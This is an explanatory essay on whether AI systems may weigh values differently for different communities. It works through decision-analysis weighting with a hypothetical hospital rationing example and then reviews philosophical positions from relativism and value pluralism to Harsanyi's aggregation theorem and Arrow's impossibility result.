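# Metric Pluralism: Whether AI Systems May Weigh Values Differently for Different Communities

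## What it means to weigh values differently

Metric pluralism is the view that an AI system may legitimately weigh values differently for different communities when it makes moral decisions. A value weighting is the relative importance the system gives to each value when values conflict. It determines, for example, how much fairness the system will give up for a certain gain in welfare, or how far it will override people's wishes to keep them safe. Such conflicts arise wherever software makes or advises on decisions about people, in hospitals, law and public administration. Universalism, in this debate, is the view that the system should use the same weighting everywhere. A position between the two allows local weightings above a shared floor of constraints that no community may override.

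A system could store a set of value weights, with any rules attached, as a weighting profile and load it for a given community or setting.

The phrase "metric pluralism" has no settled use. Here, "metric" means the standard by which a decision-maker trades one value against another, but in mathematics it means a measure of distance. *Social choice using moral metrics* (Halpern, 2021) uses the mathematical sense. It treats a moral system as a black box that responds to situations with certain probabilities, and derives a distance between two such systems. Such a distance could show that two communities are far apart without showing which trade-off they disagree about.

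### The additive model

Decision analysts have a standard way to make a weighting exact. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), a manual for people who must choose between options with conflicting objectives, gives the usual formula:

V = (v1 × w1) + (v2 × w2) + (v3 × w3) + …

Each v is an option's score on one value, and each w is that value's weight. The weights add up to 1. The analyst multiplies every score by its weight, adds the results to get the option's total, V, and picks the option with the highest total. The analyst may also set an absolute minimum, the floor, on a value beforehand and strike out any option that falls below it.

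A hypothetical hospital system is choosing among three policies for rationing a treatment. It scores each policy from 0 to 1 on benefit (how much health patients gain overall), equity (how evenly the chance of treatment falls across groups of patients) and autonomy (how much patients' own choices count). The numbers are invented. Profile 1 weights benefit at 0.6, equity at 0.3 and autonomy at 0.1. Profile 2 weights them at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1.

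| Policy | Benefit | Equity | Autonomy | Total under Profile 1 | Total under Profile 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.66 |

For policy A under Profile 1, the sum is (0.9 × 0.6) + (0.4 × 0.3) + (0.6 × 0.1) = 0.54 + 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.72. The same method gives the other totals.

On totals alone, Profile 1 would select C, the policy that does most for health but gives almost no weight to what patients want. A floor of 0.3 on autonomy rules out C under both profiles, because C scores only 0.1. Profile 1 then selects A. Profile 2 selects B with or without the floor, since B already had a higher total than C.

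A heavier weight on autonomy would not have the same effect as the floor. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, A beats C by 0.69 to 0.67. But a fourth policy with full marks on benefit and equity and the same 0.1 on autonomy would win easily with a total of 0.82. Analysts call this kind of formula compensatory because a good score on one value can make up for a bad score on another. A floor prevents this when the score on the protected value falls below a certain level.

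The choice between A and B depends only on benefit and equity, since the two policies tie on autonomy. A scores 0.3 higher on benefit and 0.5 lower on equity, so its lead over B is 0.3 times the benefit weight minus 0.5 times the equity weight. The autonomy weight is fixed at 0.1, so the other two weights add up to 0.9, and A and B tie when the benefit weight is 0.5625. The hospital picks A if the benefit weight is higher than that and B if it is lower. Two communities with benefit weights of 0.45 and 0.55 would therefore both get B, while communities at 0.55 and 0.57 would get different policies. The size of the difference between two weightings is a poor guide to how often they lead to different decisions.

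The totals are on what the Government Analysis Function describes as an interval scale, where differences are meaningful but ratios are not. B's lead of 0.13 over A under Profile 2 is much bigger than A's lead of 0.03 over B under Profile 1. But the totals do not show that B is 21% better than A, or that a community that gets 0.75 under its own profile is better served than one that gets 0.72 under another.

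Adding up values also requires what analysts call mutual preferential independence, which means that the trade-off between any two values must not depend on the level of a third. Someone who won't state a preference because "it depends" may not meet this condition. For example, a doctor might give up some equity for more benefit only if the patients had agreed to it. The doctor's trade-off between equity and benefit then depends on consent, so the simple additive formula no longer represents the doctor's view.

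Philosophers have raised a similar doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) observes that people do not experience moral choices as "simple additive puzzles", and it reports Ruth Chang's argument that adding pleasure to a life without changing anything else can fail to improve it, because the pleasure upsets the balance. Brian Hedden and Daniel Muñoz reply that balance is then another dimension of value, which the original list left out. Metric pluralism does not depend on who is right, because two communities can trade equity against benefit at different rates even if nobody can write either rate as a constant.

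### Weights mean nothing without a scale

Suppose the hospital's analysts adopt a stricter equity scale that halves every equity score, so that A gets 0.2 and B gets 0.45. Patient outcomes and everyone's values stay the same. Yet under Profile 2, A now totals 0.52 and B totals 0.525, so B's lead shrinks from 0.13 to 0.005. To preserve the original trade-off, the analysts would have to double the equity weight and then scale all three weights down to add up to 1, giving roughly 0.27, 0.67 and 0.07. An equity weight of 0.5 on the old scale therefore represents the same moral view as a weight of 0.67 on the new one.

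This matters for comparisons between communities because the natural way to find out people's weights is to ask how important each value is. The Government Analysis Function rejects that method as invalid. People will give safety a very high weight because it is safety, even when the best and worst options are almost equally safe. It tells analysts to ask about the swing, which is how much it matters to go from the worst available level of safety to the best, compared with the same move on each of the other criteria.

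Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives an example in which the naive method produces a poor choice. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the analyst scales each criterion so that the worst car scores 0 and the best scores 10, the cheapest car wins by a wide margin, though it saves the buyer at most $200 and is no better than either rival on anything else.

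In principle, people could correct for this by lowering the weight on price once they saw how narrow the range was, but the studies Monat reviewed suggest that they mostly do not correct enough. On an index where 1 means full adjustment and 0 means none, two of the studies found averages of 0.34. A third found 0.12 when people rated importance directly and between 0.63 and 0.78 when they had to state trade-offs. Monat's remedy, unlike the official guide's, is to let people keep their importance ratings but fix the ends of each scale at the best and worst levels they can imagine, regardless of what is on offer. Either way, someone has to fix the scale before the weights mean anything. If a survey finds that people in one country call fairness "very important" and people in another call it "fairly important", it has not yet shown that they weigh it differently.

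### Differences that are not differences in weight

Two communities can reach different decisions with identical weights because their circumstances differ. Suppose a second hospital also uses Profile 1, but its patients gain less from policy A, so A's benefit score there is 0.8. A's total falls to 0.66 and the hospital picks B, which still has 0.69. A universalist can accept this, and can even accept weights that shift with the situation, say towards benefit during an epidemic, provided the same rule for shifting them holds in every community. Communities may also have different evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) treats it as uncontroversial that a judgement may therefore be justified in one society and not in another. The disputed claim is that the standards themselves may differ, with no rational way to choose between them.

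Communities may also have different lists of values. One may recognise duties to ancestors that another has never considered. Giving these duties a positive weight in one profile and a zero in the other still requires somebody to say what a score on that value would measure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on relativism, the philosopher J. David Velleman holds that communities construct even the available types of action differently, so they may have no common set of acts to disagree about. If Velleman is right about some pair of communities, comparing their weights is premature.

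People can also use the same word for different values. The philosopher Martin Peterson asked several hundred philosophers and students how morally similar pairs of cases were, without specifying the respects in which to compare them. In a review of Peterson's *The Ethics of Technology*, Shrader-Frechette objected that one person might be thinking of fairness and another of catastrophe, in which case their ratings are not comparable. Two populations' ratings of "fairness" are likewise not comparable if one means equal shares and the other means reward for effort.

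Localising an AI system's manner of speech does not by itself change how it weighs values. A medical chatbot can be formal with one patient and chatty with another, or discuss the family before the prognosis, and still recommend the same treatment to both. But the choice of wording can sometimes trade one value against another. If the chatbot softens bad news so much that the patient fails to take it in, it has sacrificed honesty for kindness.

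### Value pluralism, relativism and incommensurability

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values that cannot be reduced to one. Monists hold instead that there is a single ultimate value, such as well-being, and that other goods, such as friendship and knowledge, matter to the extent that they contribute to it. Moral relativism is the view that moral judgements are true or justified only relative to the standards of a group. Pluralism and relativism are easily confused because both allow for moral variety, but pluralism concerns how many basic values there are rather than what makes a moral judgement true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on value pluralism states that pluralism "does not entail relativism". Weinstock (1998), in *Moral pluralism*, adds that pluralists, unlike relativists, accept rational constraints on what can count as a moral value.

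Value pluralism does not imply that weights may vary by community. Someone could consistently hold that benefit, equity and autonomy are irreducible values and that the right weights for rationing treatment are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in every hospital. Getting from value pluralism to metric pluralism requires two more premises, that more than one weighting is acceptable and that the community is the right unit to settle which one applies. Weinstock lists the existence of "radically different but equally permissible moralities" within a society as a possible implication of pluralism, so that claim still has to be argued for.

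The implication also fails in the other direction, because a monist can be a metric pluralist. A utilitarian who believes that only well-being ultimately matters may still doubt that anyone should make decisions by calculating it. If people accept and cooperate with hospital rules that reflect local priorities, and are healthier for it, this utilitarian has a reason to favour local profiles.

Relativism offers less dependable support for weighing values differently across communities than it seems to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers think relativism does not require tolerance of other groups' practices, though many people suppose it does. On the more common version of relativism, the standards that count are those of whoever is making the judgement. A developer who accepted that version might therefore apply its own weights to everyone.

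Incommensurability is the lack of a common scale for measuring two values and trading them off. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, warns that philosophers have used the word for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". On a weak reading, people can rank two options but cannot say by how much one is better. On a stronger reading, neither option is better, and they are not equally good either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out the usual argument for the stronger reading, using an example from Joseph Raz. A person can become a lawyer or a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one. It does not seem to be, so the original two careers were not equally good.

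Philosophers disagree about what this proves. Raz concludes that no comparison holds between the careers. Chang proposes a fourth relation, "on a par", alongside better, worse and equal. John Broome thinks the example shows only that "better than" is vague. All three accounts raise much the same problem for the additive model, which must specify how much of one value makes up for a given amount of another. If equity and benefit are incommensurable, a switching point of 0.5625 is more precise than the facts allow. Some writers take the further step of arguing from this to local weights.

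### Weightings in language models

The hospital's profile is a short list of numbers that anyone can read. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, seldom contain such a list. A model's "weights" are the billions of numbers that training adjusts inside the network, and none of them is labelled fairness or autonomy. Developers can write down how a model should rank its values, or [build a profile into it by various methods], but researchers usually have to infer from the model's behaviour how it actually weighs them.

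A single choice reveals little about how a model weighs values. If a model given the hospital's options picks A over B, we can infer that it gives benefit more than 5/3 the weight of equity, but only if it scored the policies as the hospital did. A model with Profile 2's weights could also pick A if it scored A's benefits and fairness higher than the hospital did. Researchers therefore use many conflicts and vary them.

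*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that a priority is a relative ordering, which shows only when values compete. The researchers gave ten models a standard 40-item values questionnaire and then 1,440 questions that set one value against another, such as security against independence in a proposal for mass surveillance. Another model scored the answers, and its scores agreed with human raters' scores about as well as the raters agreed with each other. Because models differ in expressive style, the researchers subtracted each model's own average before comparing priorities. Tradition and care for people close at hand rose in priority from the questionnaire to the conflict questions in all ten models, while concern for all people and for nature fell in eight. The values a model endorses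 in the abstract are therefore weak evidence of how it will trade them off in a concrete case.

Forced choices can also fail to reveal a preference. In *Are We Aligned?* (2025), language models consistently ranked safety above both human autonomy and transparency, but when fairness conflicted with privacy, more than half of some models' responses showed no clear preference. Those responses don't support assigning a precise weight to fairness for those models.

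*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gets closer to explicit weights. It evaluates trade-offs in language models using a cognitive-science model of polite speech, which explains what a speaker says by the weights the speaker places on competing aims. The resulting weights are reliable only to the extent that these aims are the ones shaping the language models' responses.

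A model's activations, the internal signals it produces as it processes a request, offer some evidence beyond its behaviour. In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) tried to predict from activations which of two conflicting values would prevail. Across five models, their method scored between 0.69 and 0.81 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and it did worse when both values were protective. Pushing one small model's activations in a chosen direction shifted its trade-offs as intended on all eight pairs of values they tested.

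## The case for one weighting everywhere

Universalists think a developer who can set a model's trade-offs should set them once for everyone. They accept that two hospitals may rightly choose different policies if their patients differ, but they object if the hospitals treat the same kind of patients differently, on the same evidence, because people in one area care more about equity. Universalists can hold this view without believing that morality is simple or that their own society understands it best.

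### Truth and error

One argument for this position starts from moral truth:

1. Moral judgements are true or false for everyone, wherever they live.
2. Some of these judgements concern trade-offs, such as how much equity a hospital may give up for a certain gain in health.
3. If two communities have the same evidence and disagree about such a trade-off, at least one of them is mistaken.
4. An AI system should not act on a mistake just because the people around it share it.

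The system should therefore use the correct trade-off everywhere.

Moral objectivism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term, includes the view that moral judgements are true or false for everyone. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, gives an example of how a moral disagreement can differ from a clash of tastes. Emma thinks that she and Fred have a duty to give up their holidays and donate the money to charity, and Fred thinks they don't. Both would like to keep going on holiday, but only if it is morally permissible. Since their desires match, they must differ in their beliefs, which can be false.

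But objectivism can be true without determining exactly which weights the hospital should use. The correct morality might forbid ignoring equity and still permit any benefit weight between 0.4 and 0.6, in which case neither community is mistaken. And if exactly one weighting is correct, someone still has to find it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Europeans in the modern era mostly took their own values to be superior to those of other cultures. In 1947, while the United Nations was debating universal human rights, the American Anthropological Association declared that there was no way to show one culture's values to be better than another's. An objectivist will think the anthropologists went too far, but the history is still a reason to be suspicious of a developer who always concludes that other cultures are the ones mistaken.

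The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a kind of universalism that does not depend on the developer having found the right values. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), a man asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would fulfill his request without giving him what he wants. Yudkowsky would have a superintelligent AI handle moral mistakes similarly. It would predict what people would want if they knew more, had more time to think, had more of the character they aspire to, and had matured together. It would then act on the wishes that cohere.

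Coherence depends on how strong and settled people's wishes are, as well as how many people share them, so a strong and settled wish of 10% of humanity might cancel out a weak and confused wish of 60%. Yudkowsky also suggested that preventing an outcome should take less agreement than bringing one about, but later in the same essay he made this rule optional. Where predicted wishes diverge, the AI would leave people's options open. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, illustrates this with pizza toppings. Nearly everyone would want the AI to stop a rogue machine from killing them, but they would not all want the same pizza, so the AI should stop the machine and not choose anyone's toppings.

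The method is therefore the same for everyone, but its results can differ. The two hospitals would get the same weighting only if their communities came to agree once better informed. Yudkowsky thought it "quite unlikely that there is a grand unifying theory" of what to care about, and the AI researcher Joel Leibo and colleagues reject the expectation that people would converge. If the communities still disagreed about benefit and equity, the AI might let each hospital follow its own policy.

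No hospital can apply this method today. Arbital describes it as a goal for an extremely advanced AI whose makers are extremely confident they can align it, not for anyone's first attempt. Yudkowsky warns that people trying to help a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to be carrying out someone's true wishes over that person's protests. A developer who overrides a community's weights today, on the grounds that its members would change their minds if they knew more, is much like that politician.

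### Like cases

A second argument makes no claim about which weighting is correct:

1. If two cases are alike in every morally relevant respect, they call for the same decision.
2. Where a patient lives is not in itself a morally relevant respect.
3. With local profiles, two patients who differ only in where they live can get different decisions.

Local profiles are unjust because they can make a patient's treatment depend on where the patient lives. Suppose two patients have the same illness, prognosis and wishes, but live near hospitals that use different profiles. One patient could be treated and the other not, and it would be hard to justify that difference to the untreated patient.

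A more modest version of the case is that consistency is valuable for its own sake. Robinson quotes the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Vincent Chiao, who see value in applying a rule consistently even when people disagree fundamentally about what the rule should be. People can plan around a rule they dislike as long as they know what it is. But this does little to support a worldwide weighting, since people can also plan around a local rule if the hospital publishes it and sticks to it.

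Everyone can accept that like cases deserve like treatment, because the principle doesn't specify which differences matter. People disagree about whether community membership is one of them. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, point out that a person's identity sometimes matters morally. A group may let someone choose lunch on their birthday, for example, and cultural background and lived experience shape people's moral perspectives.

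A patient's membership in a community could matter to a rationing decision for at least three reasons. First, it may be evidence of what the patient values. But then the patient's own values are what count, and the hospital should ask about them, since many people disagree with their neighbours. Second, members may have built up a common fund and decided together how to spend it, which gives them a claim to have their decision respected. This is a better reason, but it doesn't cover a visitor, or a resident who was never allowed to vote. Third, people may have relied on the local rule, for example when they chose their insurance. That is a reason not to change the rule suddenly, but it gives little reason to have a different rule in the first place.

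So the premise that location is irrelevant in itself looks right, but location often comes with things that are relevant. A universalist can respond by adding "what the community has fairly decided" to the values that the single weighting covers. But if a fair local decision can change which policy wins, the supposedly single weighting will favor A in one place and B in another for the same patients, and the universalist has conceded most of what the metric pluralist wanted.

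Adopting a single weighting would not ensure that like cases are treated alike either. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) call a system's policy coherent if its verdicts respond to changes in the morally relevant features of a case and otherwise stay the same. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in three simulated jobs. In one, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak but has been told to wait for a legal review before intervening. They wrote five versions of each dilemma that differed only in wording, and ran each version 100 times at each of five levels of severity. In the worst case, rewording changed how often a model took a given action by 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points on at least one dilemma. In these tests, the wording of a case could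 affect a model's actions more than any plausible difference between two communities' weights would.

### The reformer

A community's own weighting does not settle what is right there. If it did, a society that gave no weight to the freedom of the people it enslaved would do nothing wrong by enslaving them, and anyone in that society who condemned slavery would be mistaken by definition. The same would be true of a critic of caste in a society that approves of caste. But these critics were not mistaken. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* reports that many critics of relativism consider this kind of consequence the most serious objection to it.

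Relativists who judge by the standards of whoever is speaking can truly say that slavery was wrong, because their own standards condemn it. This helps a modern reader more than it helps a reformer whose own society approved of slavery. The relativist could make truth relative to individuals instead of groups, but then the slaveholder's judgement would be as true for the slaveholder as the reformer's was for the reformer. The reformer could instead argue, as some did, that slavery violated something else the society believed, such as the equality of all souls before God. But then slavery would be wrong only if the society happened to hold a belief that condemned it.

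The best reply is that metric pluralists need not be relativists. They can hold that slavery is wrong everywhere, that some weightings are therefore unacceptable everywhere, and that communities may choose only among the rest. The reformer's argument does not apply to this position.

It does leave the practical worry that an AI system that takes its weights from current local opinion will tend to side against reformers, whether or not they are right. But a universal weighting taken from current opinion would do the same. Arbital suggests that ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence would have told it to aim for glorious deaths in battle. If someone had fixed a single weighting for the whole world when most societies accepted slavery, the system would not have taken the abolitionists' side in any country. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to extrapolate people's moral growth for this reason,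 so that it could discover which of today's ordinary practices will horrify later generations. Keeping chimpanzees in cages is one candidate. Reformers need a way to get the weights revised, and either kind of system can be built with or without one.

### Uncertainty

Universalists can also begin by admitting that they do not know the right weighting:

1. Nobody knows for certain which weighting is right.
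2. Someone who is uncertain between moral theories should take account of how likely each theory is to be true and how much is at stake if it is.
3. How likely a theory is depends on the evidence for it, and the evidence does not change at a border.

The same hedged weighting is therefore appropriate everywhere.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend a version of the second premise. One of their examples is a government considering a carbon tax. Its members know exactly what the tax would do to people alive now and to people in the future, but they do not know how to weigh the interests of one group against the other. The authors' default rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option:

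Expected choiceworthiness = (p1 × c1) + (p2 × c2) + …

Each p is the probability that a theory is true, and each c is the option's choiceworthiness according to that theory.

Robinson applies the rule to Emma and Fred. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they have a duty to donate their holiday money. If they do, keeping the money is very bad, say −10. If they don't, donating it is a mild waste, say −1. (The numbers are invented.) Keeping the money then has an expected choiceworthiness of −5 and donating it −0.5, so they should donate. With these stakes, they should donate whenever the chance of a duty is above 1 in 11. MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Why maximize expected choice-worthiness?*, argue against two rival rules. Under "My Favorite Theory", people follow the theory they find most probable, and under "My Favorite Option", they choose whatever is most likely to be right. If Emma and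 Fred thought there was a 40% chance of a duty, they could keep the money under either rival rule, however serious the wrong might be.

One difficulty is that the figures of −10 and −1 must be on the same scale, and Emma's and Fred's theories do not supply one, just as nothing in the hospital's data determined how to score equity. Some theories only rank options, and others leave some options incomparable. MacAskill and colleagues recognise these problems and defend different rules for cases where the expectation is not well defined.

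The more serious difficulty for universalism is the premise about evidence. MacAskill and colleagues ask what a single decision-maker should do, and they deliberately leave open whether the probabilities are those the decision-maker actually has or those the decision-maker ought to have. If they are the actual ones, two communities with different convictions can follow the same rule and reach different weightings. To get a single weighting, the universalist must say that everyone ought to have the same probabilities given the same evidence. That is plausible for the chance of rain but much less clear for moral theories, because people also disagree about what counts as evidence for a moral theory.

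### One weighting by aggregation

Someone who cannot prove that a weighting is correct might instead build one from everyone's views. Robinson distinguishes three ways an AI system could respond to moral disagreement among the people it affects. A moral solution applies a theory or set of principles and largely ignores who believes what. A compromise solution uses people's views as inputs to a fair settlement, as friends might when one wants to ski and the other to snorkel. An epistemic solution uses people's views as evidence of what is true, as someone might when two people disagree about whether the cinema is open.

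Robinson considers moral solutions the weakest. Developers who pick the theory they believe in may well pick the wrong one. If they look instead for principles that everyone accepts, such as human rights, they will have to deal with the disagreements that remain. Robinson recommends choosing between compromise and epistemic solutions case by case, according to which carries less moral risk. That depends largely on the quality of the information and on what the system uses it for. A compromise based on healthcare preferences inferred from people's Amazon purchases may be much riskier than an epistemic solution that draws on the views of moral philosophers, but the compromise could be less risky if it had better information and the epistemic solution had worse.

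Neither a compromise nor an epistemic solution automatically produces one weighting for the world because, as Robinson observes, the system's decisions will vary with the people whose views it takes into account. Universalists therefore have to argue for including everyone. They have a good argument if people's views are evidence, because a hospital that consults only its own region ignores most of that evidence, but a weaker one if the aim is a fair settlement, because people who will never use the hospital are not obviously parties to the settlement.

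One real proposal of this kind concerns kidney exchanges, which match donors with patients. Freedman and colleagues, whose work Robinson describes, asked people which characteristics should give a patient priority and how to weigh them against one another. They combined the answers into a single set of weights and used it to improve the matching algorithm.

Averaging the two hospital profiles gives weights of 0.5 for benefit, 0.4 for equity and 0.1 for autonomy. Policy A then scores 0.67 and policy B scores 0.72, so both communities get B. The community with Profile 2 would have chosen B anyway, while the community with Profile 1 would have chosen A. The profiles count equally in the average, but B wins because its lead under Profile 2 is more than four times A's lead under Profile 1. With C excluded by the autonomy floor, the combined weighting would select A only if Profile 1 counted for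 more than 81% of it.

An epistemic solution can produce the same average. A system that gave each profile a 50% chance of being correct, and treated their totals as comparable, would also calculate 0.67 and 0.72. It would recommend B in both places because B has the higher expected value, not because B is a fair compromise. Whether the first community has grounds for complaint depends on whether the system was supposed to maximize expected value or find a fair compromise.

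The economist John Harsanyi supplied the best-known argument for adding up people's values in this way, in a theorem he published in 1955. It has three main assumptions:

- Each person's preferences, including preferences between gambles with known probabilities, satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory. Among other things, this means that the person can compare any two options and does not prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.
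- Society's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
- If everyone is indifferent between two options, society is indifferent too. If nobody prefers the second option and at least one person prefers the first, society prefers the first.

Harsanyi proved that society must then rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities:

W = (a1 × U1) + (a2 × U2) + …

Each U measures how highly one person values the option, and each a is a positive number for how much that person counts. If we treat each community as a person and its profile total as its utility, any social ranking that meets the assumptions is also an additive weighting somewhere between the two profiles. The theorem does not determine where between them it falls. Giving each community an equal say requires a further argument about impartiality and a way to compare the communities' utilities.

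Critics have also questioned the assumption about society's preferences. Suppose two equally needy patients could receive the same kidney, and society values their lives equally. On Harsanyi's assumptions, society should be indifferent between giving the kidney to one of them outright and tossing a coin. Many people think the coin toss is fairer, as the economist Peter Diamond pointed out in 1967.

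Even if all the assumptions hold, they don't always favour the same policy everywhere. Society could also choose A in the first hospital and B in the second. If each community cares only about its own hospital, the first prefers this to B in both, and the second is indifferent. Harsanyi's third assumption then requires society to prefer it too. But if each community cares equally about both hospitals, the second objects to A anywhere, and the equally weighted sum favours B in both. Much therefore depends on whether communities see their weights as a preference about how to run their own affairs or as a judgement about how hospitals ought to treat people. Universalists are right that moral views are usually of the second kind, since people who think it unjust to neglect the worst-off patients rarely think it unjust only in their own town.

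But people who see their weights as judgements about what is true have little reason to be satisfied with an average. Arbital describes two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron by a factor of a million. Both would be unhappy if someone programmed an AI with a compromise figure, but they could still agree to give it a sound method for working out the answer. Universalists drawn to coherent extrapolated volition hope for a similar agreement on method in ethics. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem (2026)* argues that agreement on a fair procedure is not enough to align a system, because it mainly addresses whose objectives the system serves and leaves other sources of misalignment in place.

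### Limits of fair aggregation

Harsanyi's approach requires information about how strongly people prefer one option to another. If the system has only their rankings, a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow limits how it can combine them. Baum and Slavkovik list three conditions that Arrow showed no method of combining rankings can satisfy together: the group prefers one option to another if everyone does, no single person dictates the result, and the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. The theorem applies when there are at least three options, people may rank them in any order, and the group's ranking must be complete and consistent.

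The hospital example shows the problem if we set aside the autonomy floor and add a third community with weights of 0.3 for benefit, 0.1 for equity and 0.6 for autonomy. Profile 1 ranks the policies C, A, B. Profile 2 ranks them B, C, A. The third community ranks them A, B, C. Two of the three communities then prefer C to A, two prefer A to B, and two prefer B to C, so whichever policy the system picks, a majority would prefer another.

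The floor removes C and breaks the cycle, and A then beats B by two communities to one. But averaging the three profiles gives B a score of 0.69 and A 0.67. Majority voting and averaging both treat the communities equally but lead to different policies, so someone has to decide which method to use. Baum and Slavkovik argue that this is a moral decision, as are the decisions about whose views count and how to measure them. In their view, aggregating people's views only moves the moral choices developers had hoped to avoid, often to where they are harder to see.

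They also discuss the economist Amartya Sen's 1970 proof that respect for unanimous preferences can conflict with letting individuals have the final say over certain matters of their own. In one of their examples, a person considers nudity intrinsically wrong and wants their own phone to block it. A phone that followed the combined opinion of all users would violate that person's autonomy. A universalist could reply that the single weighting should include a right to decide such things for oneself. This seems correct for phones, but it helps less with a rationing policy, which no patient can choose alone.

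Henselmans and colleagues draw a more sweeping conclusion in a 2026 manuscript, *Unified AI alignment is impossible*. Libert and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the manuscript, summarise its claim as that no single system can be fairly aligned with multiple stakeholders. They add that paradoxes like Sen's cannot arise when every stakeholder prefers the same option and every relevant authority permits it, but a system hardly needs a theory of aggregation for those cases. Impossibility theorems in this field show that certain conditions cannot all hold at once. A universalist can accept such a result and give up one of the conditions, as Harsanyi in effect gave up Arrow's restriction to rankings. The force of the manuscript's claim therefore depends on how much a system must do to count as fair.

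These results don't support local weights either, because Arrow's theorem applies to a town council as much as to the whole world. People who live near the same hospital also disagree with each other, and a profile for their community has to combine their views.

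## The case for letting each community set its own weights

Metric pluralists cannot make their case just by pointing to the universalist's difficulties, because no neutral way of combining people's views exists at any scale. They need a positive reason for letting a community settle its own trade-offs. Relativists hold that a community's own standards make its weighting right. People who think values are incommensurable hold that no single weighting is uniquely right, so somebody has to choose. A democrat can believe that one weighting is right and still think people may adopt another for themselves. Some AI researchers set aside whether a weighting is right and ask which arrangement would keep the peace.

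### Relativism

In *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, Velleman bases the case for relativism on the observations that people live by incompatible moral norms and that nobody has ever shown one set of norms to be valid for everyone. He admits that these observations prove nothing, but they raise the question of whether several moralities could each be valid locally.

He answers that "wrong" works like "tall". Someone can be tall for an Mbuti and not tall for a Kikuyu, and it makes no sense to ask whether that person is simply tall. Similarly, he argues, an act can be wrong only for the members of some community. In his example, the Kikuyu say that female circumcision is not wrong, the Mbuti say that it is, and both may be speaking the truth. The two groups disagree about what to do, but there is no single claim that one accepts and the other rejects.

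The hard part is explaining why a local custom gives anyone a reason to act. An anthropologist can record that the Kikuyu permit a practice without approving of it herself. Velleman compares moral claims to directions. "Washington Square is straight ahead" is useful to someone walking south on Fifth Avenue. "Washington Square is straight ahead of David Velleman at noon on 1 January 2020" can express the same fact, but it helps only a walker who knows that he is Velleman and what time it is. Similarly, the Mbuti can guide one another's actions by saying "this is wrong", whereas "this is wrong for the Mbuti" only gives information.

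On this account, reasons get their force from people's need to live together. To deal with each other as persons, people must be able to interpret each other quickly, so they converge on what to take seriously, what to resent and whom to admire. In a community that admires scholars, the fact that a woman is a widely cited scholar is a reason to admire her, though the same fact may carry no weight elsewhere. The community's habits determine how much each reason weighs, rather than being a further reason themselves.

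Velleman's view comes close to describing two hospitals with identical scores and different profiles. It differs from the universalist's suggestion of adding "what the community has fairly decided" to a single list of values, because for Velleman community membership sets the weights but is not itself weighed.

But the theory is less useful to an AI developer than it seems. A Californian company that writes a profile for another country is describing other people's values, as an anthropologist does. By Velleman's own test, the statement "In this community, equity outweighs benefit" gives the company no guidance, because the company's reasons come from its own way of life. If relativism is true, the local weighting may be right for the members, but whether an outsider's system should act on it is still an open question. A hospital that configures its own system avoids this problem, since its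 staff belong to the community.

Velleman sets limits on what a morality can be like. He distinguishes universal norms, which would hold independently of any perspective, from ubiquitous norms, which hold separately within every perspective. He denies that any norms are universal or that any moral norm must be ubiquitous. However, human nature restricts what people can converge on, since everyone dislikes pain and separation, and the need to coordinate favours mutual benefit. If two people are rowing a boat with one oar each, neither can shirk without sending it in circles. Velleman therefore expects every way of life to be recognisably moral, though some of these moralities will be appalling. He also allows that some ways of life are more advanced than others, in that they make people better able to understand one another.

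These limits are too loose to exclude many weightings. A rationing rule that gave the lowest caste almost nothing could be intelligible to everyone, including members of that caste. Velleman also writes as if each person belonged to exactly one well-defined community, which he calls a false but helpful idealisation. This idealisation gives little guidance to a system that must pick a profile for a patient who belongs to three communities.

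### A limited number of true moralities

The philosopher David Wong defends a more restrictive theory he calls pluralistic relativism, which holds that several moralities are true, but not all of them. In an interview with Marshall in *The Pluralist*, Wong compares moralities to bridges. People invented bridges and can build them in many ways, but many designs would fail to get people across with the materials available. Morality, in his view, serves to promote cooperation without relying on force and to help individuals order their conflicting motives.

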